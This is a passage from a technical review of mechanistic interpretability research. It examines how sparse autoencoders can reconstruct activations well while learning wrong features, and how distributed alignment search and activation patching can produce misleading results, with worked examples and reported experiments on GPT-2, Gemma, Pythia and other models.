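It is also unclear whether the revived latents are useful. Chaudhry and colleagues use the similarity between dictionary vectors as a sign of quality, but they judge it inconsistently. At an L0 of 32, the 90th percentile of this similarity was higher for the new method than for TopK on Pythia (0.63 versus 0.33) but lower on Llama (0.14 versus 0.31), and they mark both results as improvements. They leave a full test of whether people can interpret the latents to future work. They also suggest that some latents on Llama stayed inactive because the training text contained too few examples of rare concepts, which no change to the loss would fix.

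## Sparse autoencoders that reconstruct well from wrong features

Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and prefer the design with lower error at a given L0. This assumes that a dictionary with lower error is closer to the directions the network uses. Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so researchers test the assumption on artificial activations. They pick a set of feature directions, decide how often each feature is active, and add up the active ones to make each activation. They can then check whether a trained SAE finds the original directions. In several of these tests, a wrong dictionary had lower error than the correct one.

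### Feature hedging

The simplest case has two features and an SAE with only one latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies a pair in which the second feature occurs only with the first, as "dog" occurs only with "animal". Let the features be orthogonal unit vectors f₁ and f₂. Suppose 30 percent of activations are f₁ alone, 10 percent are f₁ + f₂, and the rest are zero. One latent can't represent both features separately, so the best outcome for interpretability would be for it to represent f₁ and ignore f₂.

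Let the latent's dictionary vector d lie at an angle θ from f₁ toward f₂, and let its strength be the dot product of d with the activation. The squared error is then sin²θ when f₁ occurs alone and 1 − sin 2θ when both occur, so the average error is

0.3·sin²θ + 0.1·(1 − sin 2θ)

The error is 0.1 at θ = 0, where the latent is exactly f₁, but it reaches its minimum of 0.070 at θ ≈ 17 degrees, where d = 0.96f₁ + 0.29f₂. For small angles (in radians), tilting the vector increases the error by about 0.3θ² on the activations with f₁ alone and reduces it by about 0.2θ on those with both features, so a slight tilt always lowers the total error.

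Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. A sparsity penalty doesn't prevent it here, because the mixed latent is active on exactly the same inputs as the correct one. When they made f₂ less likely to occur when f₁ was present, the latent included a negative component of f₂ instead.

To look for hedging in Gemma 2 2B, they added 64 new latents to each trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had been hedging, it should lose the part that a new latent now represents. The old dictionary vectors did move along the new ones more than along random directions. The effect was largest in narrow SAEs and shrank as the width grew from 128 to 65,536 latents, but never reached zero. In one case, a new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along its direction responded to "rel", an attribute that such links use.

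### The effect of a wrong L0

An SAE with enough latents can still hedge if too few of them can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) created 50 orthogonal features in a 100-dimensional space, with random correlations between them and an average of 11 active at a time. An SAE with 50 latents and an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly.

At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, and this mixing reduced reconstruction error. The trained SAE had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary when it was also limited to an L0 of 5. A researcher who compared the two by reconstruction error would reject the correct dictionary.

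For example, suppose there are two features, f₁ occurs alone 40 percent of the time, both occur together 40 percent of the time, and only one latent may be active. The correct dictionary misses f₂ whenever both occur, so its average error is 0.4. Replacing the first latent with a 60/40 mixture of the features lowers the error to 0.154. Keeping the first latent at f₁ and pointing the second halfway between f₁ and f₂ lowers it to zero, because each kind of input then has its own latent, but no latent represents f₂.

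Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when the limit on active latents is below the number of features in some inputs, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error. On such an input, some latent i is active while another feature j is present but left out of the reconstruction. Tilting latent i's vector toward feature j by an amount ε reduces the error on these inputs by about 2ε·mᵢ·mⱼ, where mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of the two features. On other inputs, the error rises by at most an amount proportional to ε². When ε is small enough, the decrease is larger than the increase, so gradient descent moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

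In an experiment with five features and a true L0 of 2, researchers started an SAE at the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8. Training then mixed the features. Each latent picked up positive amounts of features that tended to occur with its own and negative amounts of features that tended not to. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might therefore contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter".

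The theorem assumes a TopK SAE that uses the same vectors to encode and decode, has no added constants, and has features at right angles. Under these assumptions a positive tilt always helps, so the theorem doesn't explain the negative amounts. They probably arise because the trained SAEs add a constant vector to every reconstruction, and a latent can cancel the part that doesn't apply.

An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, but it does less damage. At an L0 of 18, many of the 50 latents were still correct. Lowering L0 gradually from 20 to 11 during training produced the right features, whereas raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong. This suggests that someone unsure of the right L0 should start high.

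### Estimating L0 from the dictionary

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a test that uses only the dictionary. The test averages the absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of dictionary vectors. If two latents should be at right angles but each contains 0.3 of the same third feature, their similarity is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of zero. More mixing should therefore raise the average. On the data with 50 features, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

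They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs near that L0 also did best at sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can identify a labeled concept. Most public SAEs whose L0 they could find had an L0 below 100, which suggests that mixed latents are common.

The test is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. In one layer of Gemma, the average similarity was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200, with its lowest point somewhere in that range. The researchers therefore look for the bend where similarity starts to rise, and they trust that bend mainly because of the probing results. There may also be no single correct L0, since at 750 some latents seemed to be active too often and others too rarely.

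Low similarity doesn't show that a dictionary is correct either, because random vectors also have low similarity. Their average absolute similarity is about 0.017 when they have 2,304 entries, the size of Gemma 2 2B's activations.

### Feature absorption

Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, but the sparsity penalty can also produce wrong latents. Suppose f₁ stands for "US city" and f₂ for "New York", so the activation for New York is f₁ + f₂. The correct dictionary reconstructs this activation with two latents, each at strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 2λ.

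The SAE can instead give the New York latent the dictionary vector (f₁ + f₂)/√2. With a strength of √2, this latent reconstructs the activation perfectly by itself, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The US city latent must now stay off for New York, and the encoder can do this with the direction f₁ − f₂, which has a dot product of 1 with the activations for other US cities and 0 with the activation for New York.

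This is called feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that the sparsity penalty falls steadily as absorption increases, while the reconstruction stays perfect. The general latent then seems to detect US cities but fails to activate on New York and perhaps a few others. These gaps are hard to notice because the examples that do activate the latent all look right.

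Hedging is worse in narrow SAEs and absorption is worse in wide ones, so changing the width to reduce one tends to worsen the other.

### Recovering few of the true features

An SAE can also miss most features even when its width and L0 are both correct. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) packed 3,200 random feature directions into a 100-dimensional space. On average, 20 features were active at a time, and they occurred independently, so there were no correlations to exploit. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. A feature counted as recovered if some dictionary vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

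When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them, so the task was possible. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features (BatchTopK found 3).

The second test was more realistic, with a few common features and many rare ones. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, so explained variance did not reflect the large difference in recovery.

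The recovered features were almost all among the most common. In this test, the most common 8 percent of features accounted for about 55 percent of all feature activations, so an SAE could reconstruct a good deal without finding the rest. Half of the features occurred in fewer than one in 2,000 activations, which makes them hard for any method to learn. That explanation doesn't apply to the first test, where every feature occurred about once in 160 activations.

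Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its limit of 20 applies to each activation individually, while the looser limits in the other designs leave the optimizer more freedom to find different solutions. They did not test this explanation directly. The artificial data may also favor TopK, whose advantage disappeared on real language models.

### Frozen baselines on real models

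For real models, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that could learn much less. If standard tests reward an SAE for finding the right features, the restricted versions should do far worse. There were three of them:

- In the frozen decoder version, the dictionary vectors are random and never change. The encoder still learns when to activate each one.
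- In the soft-frozen decoder version, the dictionary vectors can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- In the frozen encoder version, the directions that determine when each latent activates are random and fixed. The thresholds and the dictionary vectors still learn.

The main tests used Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. To test interpretability, one language model wrote a description of each latent, and another used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate the latent. Random guessing would score 0.5. The sparse probing test measured how accurately a single latent could identify a concept such as a text's language or sentiment.

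The causal editing test measured whether changing latents could alter one fact without affecting others. For example, an edit might change the model's output for the country Paris is in to Japan, while its output for the language spoken there remains French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

On interpretability, the headline result was 0.87 for the restricted versions and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The other results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160 were:

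| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

These scores are close enough that a good score can't be taken as proof that an SAE has found the model's features. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues also observed that one SAE had done most of its learning by 5 percent of the way through training, when most of its dictionary vectors were still near their random starting points. They suggest that the encoder may mainly learn to pick useful combinations from a large random dictionary, but they don't claim to have confirmed this.

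However, no single restricted version did well on everything, so the results are less damaging than the headline suggests. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on sparse probing but far below the trained SAE on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but did worse on probing. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, and in all 30 on explained variance.

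The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its vectors have almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with any particular true feature. But a vector that must keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still turn by up to 37 degrees, which in a space with thousands of dimensions is enough to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any chosen direction. They also tried a stricter minimum of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3. The editing score fell to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637, so some of the performance, but not most of it, depended on this freedom.

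Interpretability scores depend on when a latent activates, which the encoder controls. Both decoder versions can train their encoders freely, so the frozen encoder is the harder test, and only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7. In the other two model layers, all versions had editing scores between 0.48 and 0.54. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, so these small differences mean little.

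### Replies and problems with the tests

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not "a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three restricted versions and report the difference on each test.

An earlier result led to a similar debate. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights and found latents about as interpretable as those from trained models. Several interpretability researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to the automated method for scoring latents, according to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. The paper's later title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish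 Trained and Random Transformers*, also emphasizes the scores.

SAEs may also represent concepts with groups of latents, in which case tests of single latents would underrate them. Korznikov and colleagues checked this by letting the probe use five latents. The trained SAE scored 0.849 and the best restricted version scored 0.797, a gap that was wider than with one latent but still modest. Korznikov and colleagues also point out that researchers usually label and edit latents one at a time, which makes sense only if single latents are meaningful.

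The tests used to evaluate SAEs also have serious problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined SAEBench, the most widely used set of these tests, partly by running versions of them on artificial data. Chanin trained 35 SAEs and compared them with a perfect dictionary made from the true features. The perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the SAEs on a test of whether removing certain latents also removes a bias from a probe. Scores on another test, of whether removing latents damages only the intended probe, were unrelated to how well the dictionary vectors matched the true features.

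Sparse probing did best. When the concepts were combinations of features and the probe could use 16 latents, its scores had a rank correlation above 0.8 with dictionary quality. But for single features, almost every SAE exceeded 99 percent accuracy, even though the average similarity between dictionary vectors and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An SAE with a mediocre dictionary can therefore score high on probing, which may be one reason the frozen versions did so well. Chanin found that a newer version of the test, with 113 datasets instead of 5, was the most reliable overall. It would test the frozen versions better than the one Korznikov and colleagues used.

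Interpretability scores also only weakly predict how useful an SAE is for steering a model's behavior. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and found a rank correlation of only about 0.30 between interpretability and steering success. When they kept only the latents that steered best, the correlation disappeared.

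### Matryoshka SAEs

The main proposed remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a design that must reconstruct each activation several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups that include the earlier ones. The loss is the sum of the errors:

L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

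Here x̂₁ uses only the first group, x̂₂ a larger group, and x̂ₙ the whole dictionary. If the US city latent is in the first group and the New York latent is not, turning off the US city latent for New York now increases the error of x̂₁. This removes much of the incentive for absorption and encourages the SAE to put general concepts in the early groups. On artificial data with general and specific features, a standard SAE absorbed the general feature, but the Matryoshka SAE did not.

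This is not guaranteed. *HiPACE* (2026) analyzes the case where the first group has one latent, and its argument that this latent will match the general feature needs an additional assumption about the data or the optimizer.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption on Gemma 2 2B than other designs with competitive reconstruction. It also notes that Matryoshka SAEs may find different features in different training runs.

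They also bring back hedging, because each early group works like a very narrow SAE. Chanin and colleagues point out that hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it. They therefore gave the early groups less weight in the loss so that the two effects would roughly cancel. In an example with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the first group gave almost perfect latents.

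On Gemma 2 2B, they gave each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. The resulting SAEs did better than both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on sparse probing and two other measures. Chanin later found one of those two measures, the test of damage to the intended probe, unreliable, so the sparse probing result is better evidence. A single weight per group also can't balance every pair of features.

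The strongest evidence for Matryoshka SAEs comes from *SynthSAEBench*, whose artificial data contain 16,384 features with realistic correlations and hierarchies. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best of the five designs tested, even though they reconstructed the data poorly. Their latents detected the true features with an average F1 score (which combines missed and false detections) of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for probes trained with labels.

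By contrast, Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to explain what remains of the activation, had the best reconstruction but learned poor features. When the researchers made the true features overlap more, these SAEs reconstructed the data even better but recovered the features less well.

Korznikov and colleagues got a very different result on the same artificial data. They measured the average similarity between each true feature and its closest dictionary vector. At an L0 of 20, TopK scored 0.644 and Matryoshka scored 0.309, the lowest of four designs. At an L0 of 100, TopK scored 0.825 and Matryoshka scored 0.375.

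The choice of L0 may explain part of the conflict. The data have a true L0 of 34, and *SynthSAEBench* tested values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs commonly have dead latents at low L0, which may also have lowered their score at an L0 of 20. The two studies also measured recovery differently, since *SynthSAEBench* matched each latent to a different feature. Its comparison left out plain TopK, which did best for Korznikov and colleagues.

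## Subspaces and maps optimized to explain a model's behavior

Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from the network's behavior, whereas the usual SAE loss doesn't depend on what the network later does with its activations. The researcher proposes a series of steps by which the network might solve a task, then uses gradient descent to search for the part of an activation that holds the result of one step.

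### Swapping part of an activation

DAS extends activation patching. In a patching experiment, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, and replaces an activation in the base run with its value from the source run. If the output changes as the hypothesis predicts, the activation seems to carry the proposed intermediate result.

Patching individual neurons works only if the network keeps each result in its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example where it doesn't. A network decides whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. Its hidden neurons are

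h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers yes when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The inputs (1, 1) give 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the answer is yes, and every other combination gives no.

If h₁ stored x₁, copying h₁ from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) would change the answer to yes. The sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays no. The weights only rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. If a researcher rotates both activations back by 20 degrees, replaces the base's first entry with the source's, and then reapplies the rotation, the answer becomes yes.

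Nobody knows the right rotation for a real network, so DAS learns it. The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the rotation, and the loss measures how far the outputs after each swap are from those the hypothesis predicts. The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer. When the swap covers a single direction v of length 1, the new activation is

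h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

where h is the base activation and h′ is the source activation. The formula replaces the base's reading along v with the source's reading and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that compares two pairs of objects and checks whether both pairs match or both differ. They proposed that the network first works out whether each pair matches. A search over groups of neurons reached an interchange accuracy of 60 percent, and DAS reached 100 percent.

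Even when a subspace gets a perfect score, what it represents can remain unclear. In the language model BERT, DAS found a subspace that scored 100 percent for a variable representing whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". Geiger and colleagues then split this subspace into parts that represent the identities of the two words, with 97 to 98 percent accuracy. BERT may therefore have stored only the words at that point, and not the relation between them.

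### A direction made of two unrelated halves

DAS rewards any direction along which a swap has the predicted effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that such a direction needs two properties. The two inputs must have different values along it, or the swap changes nothing, and moving along it must be able to change the output. A direction can get these two properties from unrelated sources.

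Let n and d be orthogonal unit vectors. The direction n separates the two inputs but has no effect on any later layer, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The direction d can change the output but has the same value for both inputs, d·h = d·h′, so they call it dormant. It resembles the quiet axis in the two-axis example.

A swap along n alone has no effect because later layers ignore n, and a swap along d alone has none because the readings are equal. Now take the mixture v = (n + d)/√2. The difference in readings along v comes entirely from n:

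v·h′ − v·h = (n·h′ − n·h)/√2

Multiplying this by v gives the change that the patch makes to the activation:

½(n·h′ − n·h)(n + d)

The component of this change along n has no effect, but the component along d moves the activation in the dormant direction by half the difference between the inputs along n. The patch therefore causes a difference that normally has no effect on the network to affect it.

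An equal mixture also produces the largest movement along d. If v makes an angle α with n, this movement is the gap times cos α sin α, which is greatest at 45 degrees. Optimizing for a strong effect therefore favors an equal mixture.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input x. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first number is disconnected, the second is dormant and the third carries the signal. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, replacing the base's third number with the source's gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output of 5. Replacing the base's component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the source's gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2·2 + 1 = 5. The second patch gets a perfect score without changing the number that carries the signal.

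### Evidence from GPT-2

Each layer of a language model takes its input from the residual stream, a running total, and adds its output back to it. Each layer of GPT-2 Small contains an MLP, which turns the 768 numbers of the residual stream into 3,072 hidden ones and then multiplies those by a matrix to get 768 numbers again. The hidden activation therefore has at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 independent directions that are disconnected, meaning that changing the activation along them has no effect on the MLP's output.

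Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the indirect object identification task. The model has to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom met, Tom handed a letter to" with the name that occurs only once. Kevin Wang and others had already traced how GPT-2 does this. Components in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and components in later layers use it to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them and seemed to contribute almost nothing.

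DAS nevertheless found a direction in this MLP that appeared to hold the position of the name. The researchers mainly measured how much patching this direction reduced the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one. A reduction of 100 percent makes the two scores equal on average, and a larger one makes the wrong name score higher. The researchers then removed the disconnected part of the direction and patched again. The residual stream has no fully disconnected directions, so there they removed the part that the three main name-copying components cannot read.

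| What the patch replaced | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

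Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Replacing the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the correct name, which is hard to explain if the MLP carries the position. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. The test sentences used new names, places and templates, so the MLP result was not simple overfitting.

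When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect such directions in almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They recommend running DAS on the residual stream, since everything earlier layers contribute at that position has to pass through it. They also recommend checking the result with other experiments.

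The same geometry may explain why Peter Hase and others could edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it. They used ROME, a method that changes what a model recalls, such as the city where a landmark stands, with a small edit to the output matrix of one MLP. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, these edits are nearly equivalent to changing the activation along one direction, and that removing the disconnected part of that direction almost eliminates the effect. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence about where a model stores a fact.

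### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that such directions are common, but think they reflect how networks arrange information and are not mistakes.

They first apply the test to the third hidden number, which carries the signal in the copying network. Part of this direction is disconnected too, because raising the third number by 0.8 and lowering the second by 0.4 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the patch then gives 1.8 instead of 5, so it keeps only 20 percent of its effect. By this standard, the correct answer would also count as an illusion.

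The objection depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its length of 0.45, but the patching formula requires a direction of length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 gives an output of 5, which is the full effect. However, the illusory direction also keeps its full effect when treated the same way, because only one dimension of this network affects the output. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in a network this small. It is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, where up to 768 dimensions affect the output.

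A deeper objection is that whether a direction counts as illusory depends on the choice of coordinates. The copying network computes x, which equals x − x + x, so one could say that it copies its input in two ways and cancels one copy. In rotated coordinates, the illusory direction becomes the one that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network. They reply that in GPT-2, the new coordinates would have to mix an MLP with the residual stream, although MLPs and other components seem to do different jobs. They also think it unlikely that every MLP between two communicating components contains signals that cancel exactly.

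Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. They repeated the experiment and found an interchange accuracy of about 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP, close to the original results. They interpret 4 percent as a failure to find anything. They argue that the logit measure can exaggerate an effect, because a model whose confidence falls from 50.5 to 50.25 percent has lost half its logit difference without any change in behavior.

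That example is extreme, however. GPT-2 starts this task with average odds of about 33 to 1 in favor of the correct name, and a reduction of 46.7 percent lowers them to roughly 6 to 1. Several components usually contribute to such a decision, so one that moves the odds this far would be important if the effect were genuine. The objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it only had to make the model repeat the source's answer.

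Whatever it is called, the MLP patch changes the output by a route that GPT-2 does not normally use, so it would mislead a researcher who wanted to know how the model ordinarily finds the name. Wu and colleagues are right that requiring high interchange accuracy would have excluded this direction, but that safeguard works only if illusory directions always score low.

### Patches that leave the natural distribution

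Illusory patches succeed by moving the activation somewhere that natural inputs do not. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) shows that many ordinary interventions do this too. Suppose natural activations fill a disk of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disk because it is about 1.41r from the origin. Exhaustively swapping single coordinates avoids this only if the natural activations fill a box whose sides line up with the axes.

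The same effect appeared in language models. Adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and DAS each produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other.

Patched activations that leave the natural distribution are often harmless. In the copying network, the correct patch gives (1, 0, 5), although the first and third numbers are always equal on natural inputs. The mismatch does not matter because the first number is disconnected from the output. Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious when it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs.

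They construct an example with two classes, A and B, where a positive score means A. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for B. One neuron in the next layer computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs zero if the result is negative. It outputs zero for all four natural activations.

The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the silent neuron computes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The network now answers A, but only because of a neuron that never helps it recognize a natural A. Adding the difference to the second B activation also changes the answer to A, but through a neuron that natural A inputs do use, so only this second patch reveals anything about the network's usual method.

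Whether a divergence is a problem depends on the researcher's claim. Any pathway is enough to show that a patch can control a model, but showing how the model works without the patch requires a pathway that the model uses on natural inputs.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS loss that penalizes the distance between each patched activation and the average natural activation over inputs where the proposed variables have the values the swap should produce. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. But the penalty applies equally to harmless and harmful divergence, and a smaller divergence can still activate a silent pathway.

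### Planting silent pathways

In an ordinary language model, nobody can check which successful patches used the wrong pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solve this problem by adding the wrong pathways themselves. They modified four models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each added unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP, u is a chosen direction and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any test prompt. The unit is therefore silent on every test prompt, and the model's answers stay the same. A patch that pushes x far enough along u activates the unit, which then changes the output. The researchers planted 24 units at a time and ran about 1.4 million patches in total.

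They can repeat any patch with the planted units switched off. If the answer then changes back, the patch succeeded by the wrong mechanism. They call a patch pathway-dominated if the planted units supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers.

The pathways come in four kinds, which differ in how they affect the rest of the model:

- Silent pathways consist of new units that write directly to the output.
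- Hijack pathways drive one existing neuron.
- Distributed pathways spread the same drive over 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways use 128 neurons and keep each within its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unusual.

Checking single neurons easily reveals the first three kinds, because at least one neuron's activation falls outside its natural range. The in-range kind is harder to detect this way.

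In one task, the model predicts the pronoun after phrases like "The king from Paris said that", and in the other it predicts a verb that agrees with a singular or plural noun. The table gives the share of successful DAS patches that were pathway-dominated when the researchers trained DAS on the modified models.

| Model | Gender, visible kinds | Gender, in-range | Verb agreement, visible kinds | Verb agreement, in-range |
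|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90–95% | 17% | 0.2–7% | 7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 16% | 17–26% | 18% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 6% | 46–47% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 25% | 47–76% | 38% |

On the gender task, DAS found the visible pathways in every model and relied on them for most of its successes. In GPT-2, 87 to 91 percent of these patches produced the intended answer, so an accuracy threshold would not have caught the problem, as it would have for the MLP direction. On verb agreement, DAS relied on the pathways for a smaller share of its successes, which Liu and Chen attribute to a strong natural signal, though the share rose in the larger models.

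Scaling DAS directions caused problems even when the directions came from the unmodified models, which had no planted pathway to find. When the researchers applied these directions to the modified models at 0.2 to 4 times the normal strength, visible pathways still dominated 31 to 77 percent of the successes on the gender task.

Another test prevented DAS from using both the direction it had found in the unmodified model and the 32 directions with the most natural variance. If those directions contained the whole signal, the search should have failed. In GPT-2, it still succeeded on 12 to 26 percent of gender prompts with visible pathways, and every success depended mainly on the planted units.

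These results show that an optimizer will usually take an easy shortcut if one exists and the natural signal is weak. The percentages do not estimate how common such shortcuts are in ordinary models, because Liu and Chen made the pathways easy to use. Pushing x one standard deviation past the threshold changes the logit difference by about 3.

### Detecting the wrong mechanism

An obvious check is to measure how far the patched activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen scored several such measures by how often they ranked a patch that succeeded through the wrong mechanism as more suspicious than one that succeeded through the right mechanism. Random guessing would score 0.5.

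Distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the gender task, so the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. A measure based on the local shape of the natural data did equally badly, and neither exceeded 0.62 on any task. Mahalanobis distance, which worked well for the two-axis probe, ranged from 0.28 to 0.82. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

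Their own detector reruns the patched model while holding each MLP neuron in the layers after the patch within its range on natural prompts with the same answer, and measures how much of the margin between the two answers disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 for the visible pathways in all four models. Its scores for new silent units are weak evidence that it works, because the test nearly repeats the operation that defines the correct label.

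The method largely failed on in-range pathways, scoring 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. A version that also moves each layer's activation toward nearby natural activations did better in most cases, scoring 0.73 to 0.85 on both Pythia models and on verb agreement in Qwen. It scored only 0.48 on the gender task in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2. Individual scores are also unstable. When the researchers repeated one GPT-2 experiment on different hardware, the scores for successful patches changed by up to 0.21.

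### Penalizing unnatural activity in later layers

The same idea can guide the search. For each possible answer, Liu and Chen found the subspace that contains 99 percent of the variance of natural MLP activations, up to 256 dimensions. They then added a penalty to the DAS loss for the distance between the later activations and the subspace for the intended answer.

They tested this on GPT-2 with the patch in layer 2 and the planted units in layer 4. On the gender task with visible pathways, the penalty reduced the pathway-dominated share of successes from 98.5–100 percent to 4.5–4.7 percent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. DAS without the penalty had therefore found the shortcut even though the model's own mechanism was available.

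The penalty did not help when the researchers again excluded the genuine signal from the search. It reduced the number of successes, but 92 to 100 percent of the remaining successes still depended mainly on the planted units. A penalty can steer the optimizer toward a good solution only if the search includes one. The experiment also provides little evidence about in-range pathways, because DAS did not rely on them in these runs even without the penalty. Nobody has reported results for the larger models.

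### Models without planted pathways

Liu and Chen then applied the detector to unmodified models. They counted a success as suspicious if activity outside the natural ranges supplied more than a typical natural margin. For ordinary patches, including DAS, at most 0.8 percent of successes were suspicious in any model or task.

DAS also seemed free of illusory successes in GPT-2 and Pythia when parts of the activation were excluded. In Pythia-6.9B, a search that excluded the highest-variance direction and the ordinary DAS direction succeeded on 24 to 33 percent of prompts, and none of its 2,232 successes was suspicious. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the few excluded directions. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that success in an unexpected subspace need not be an illusion.

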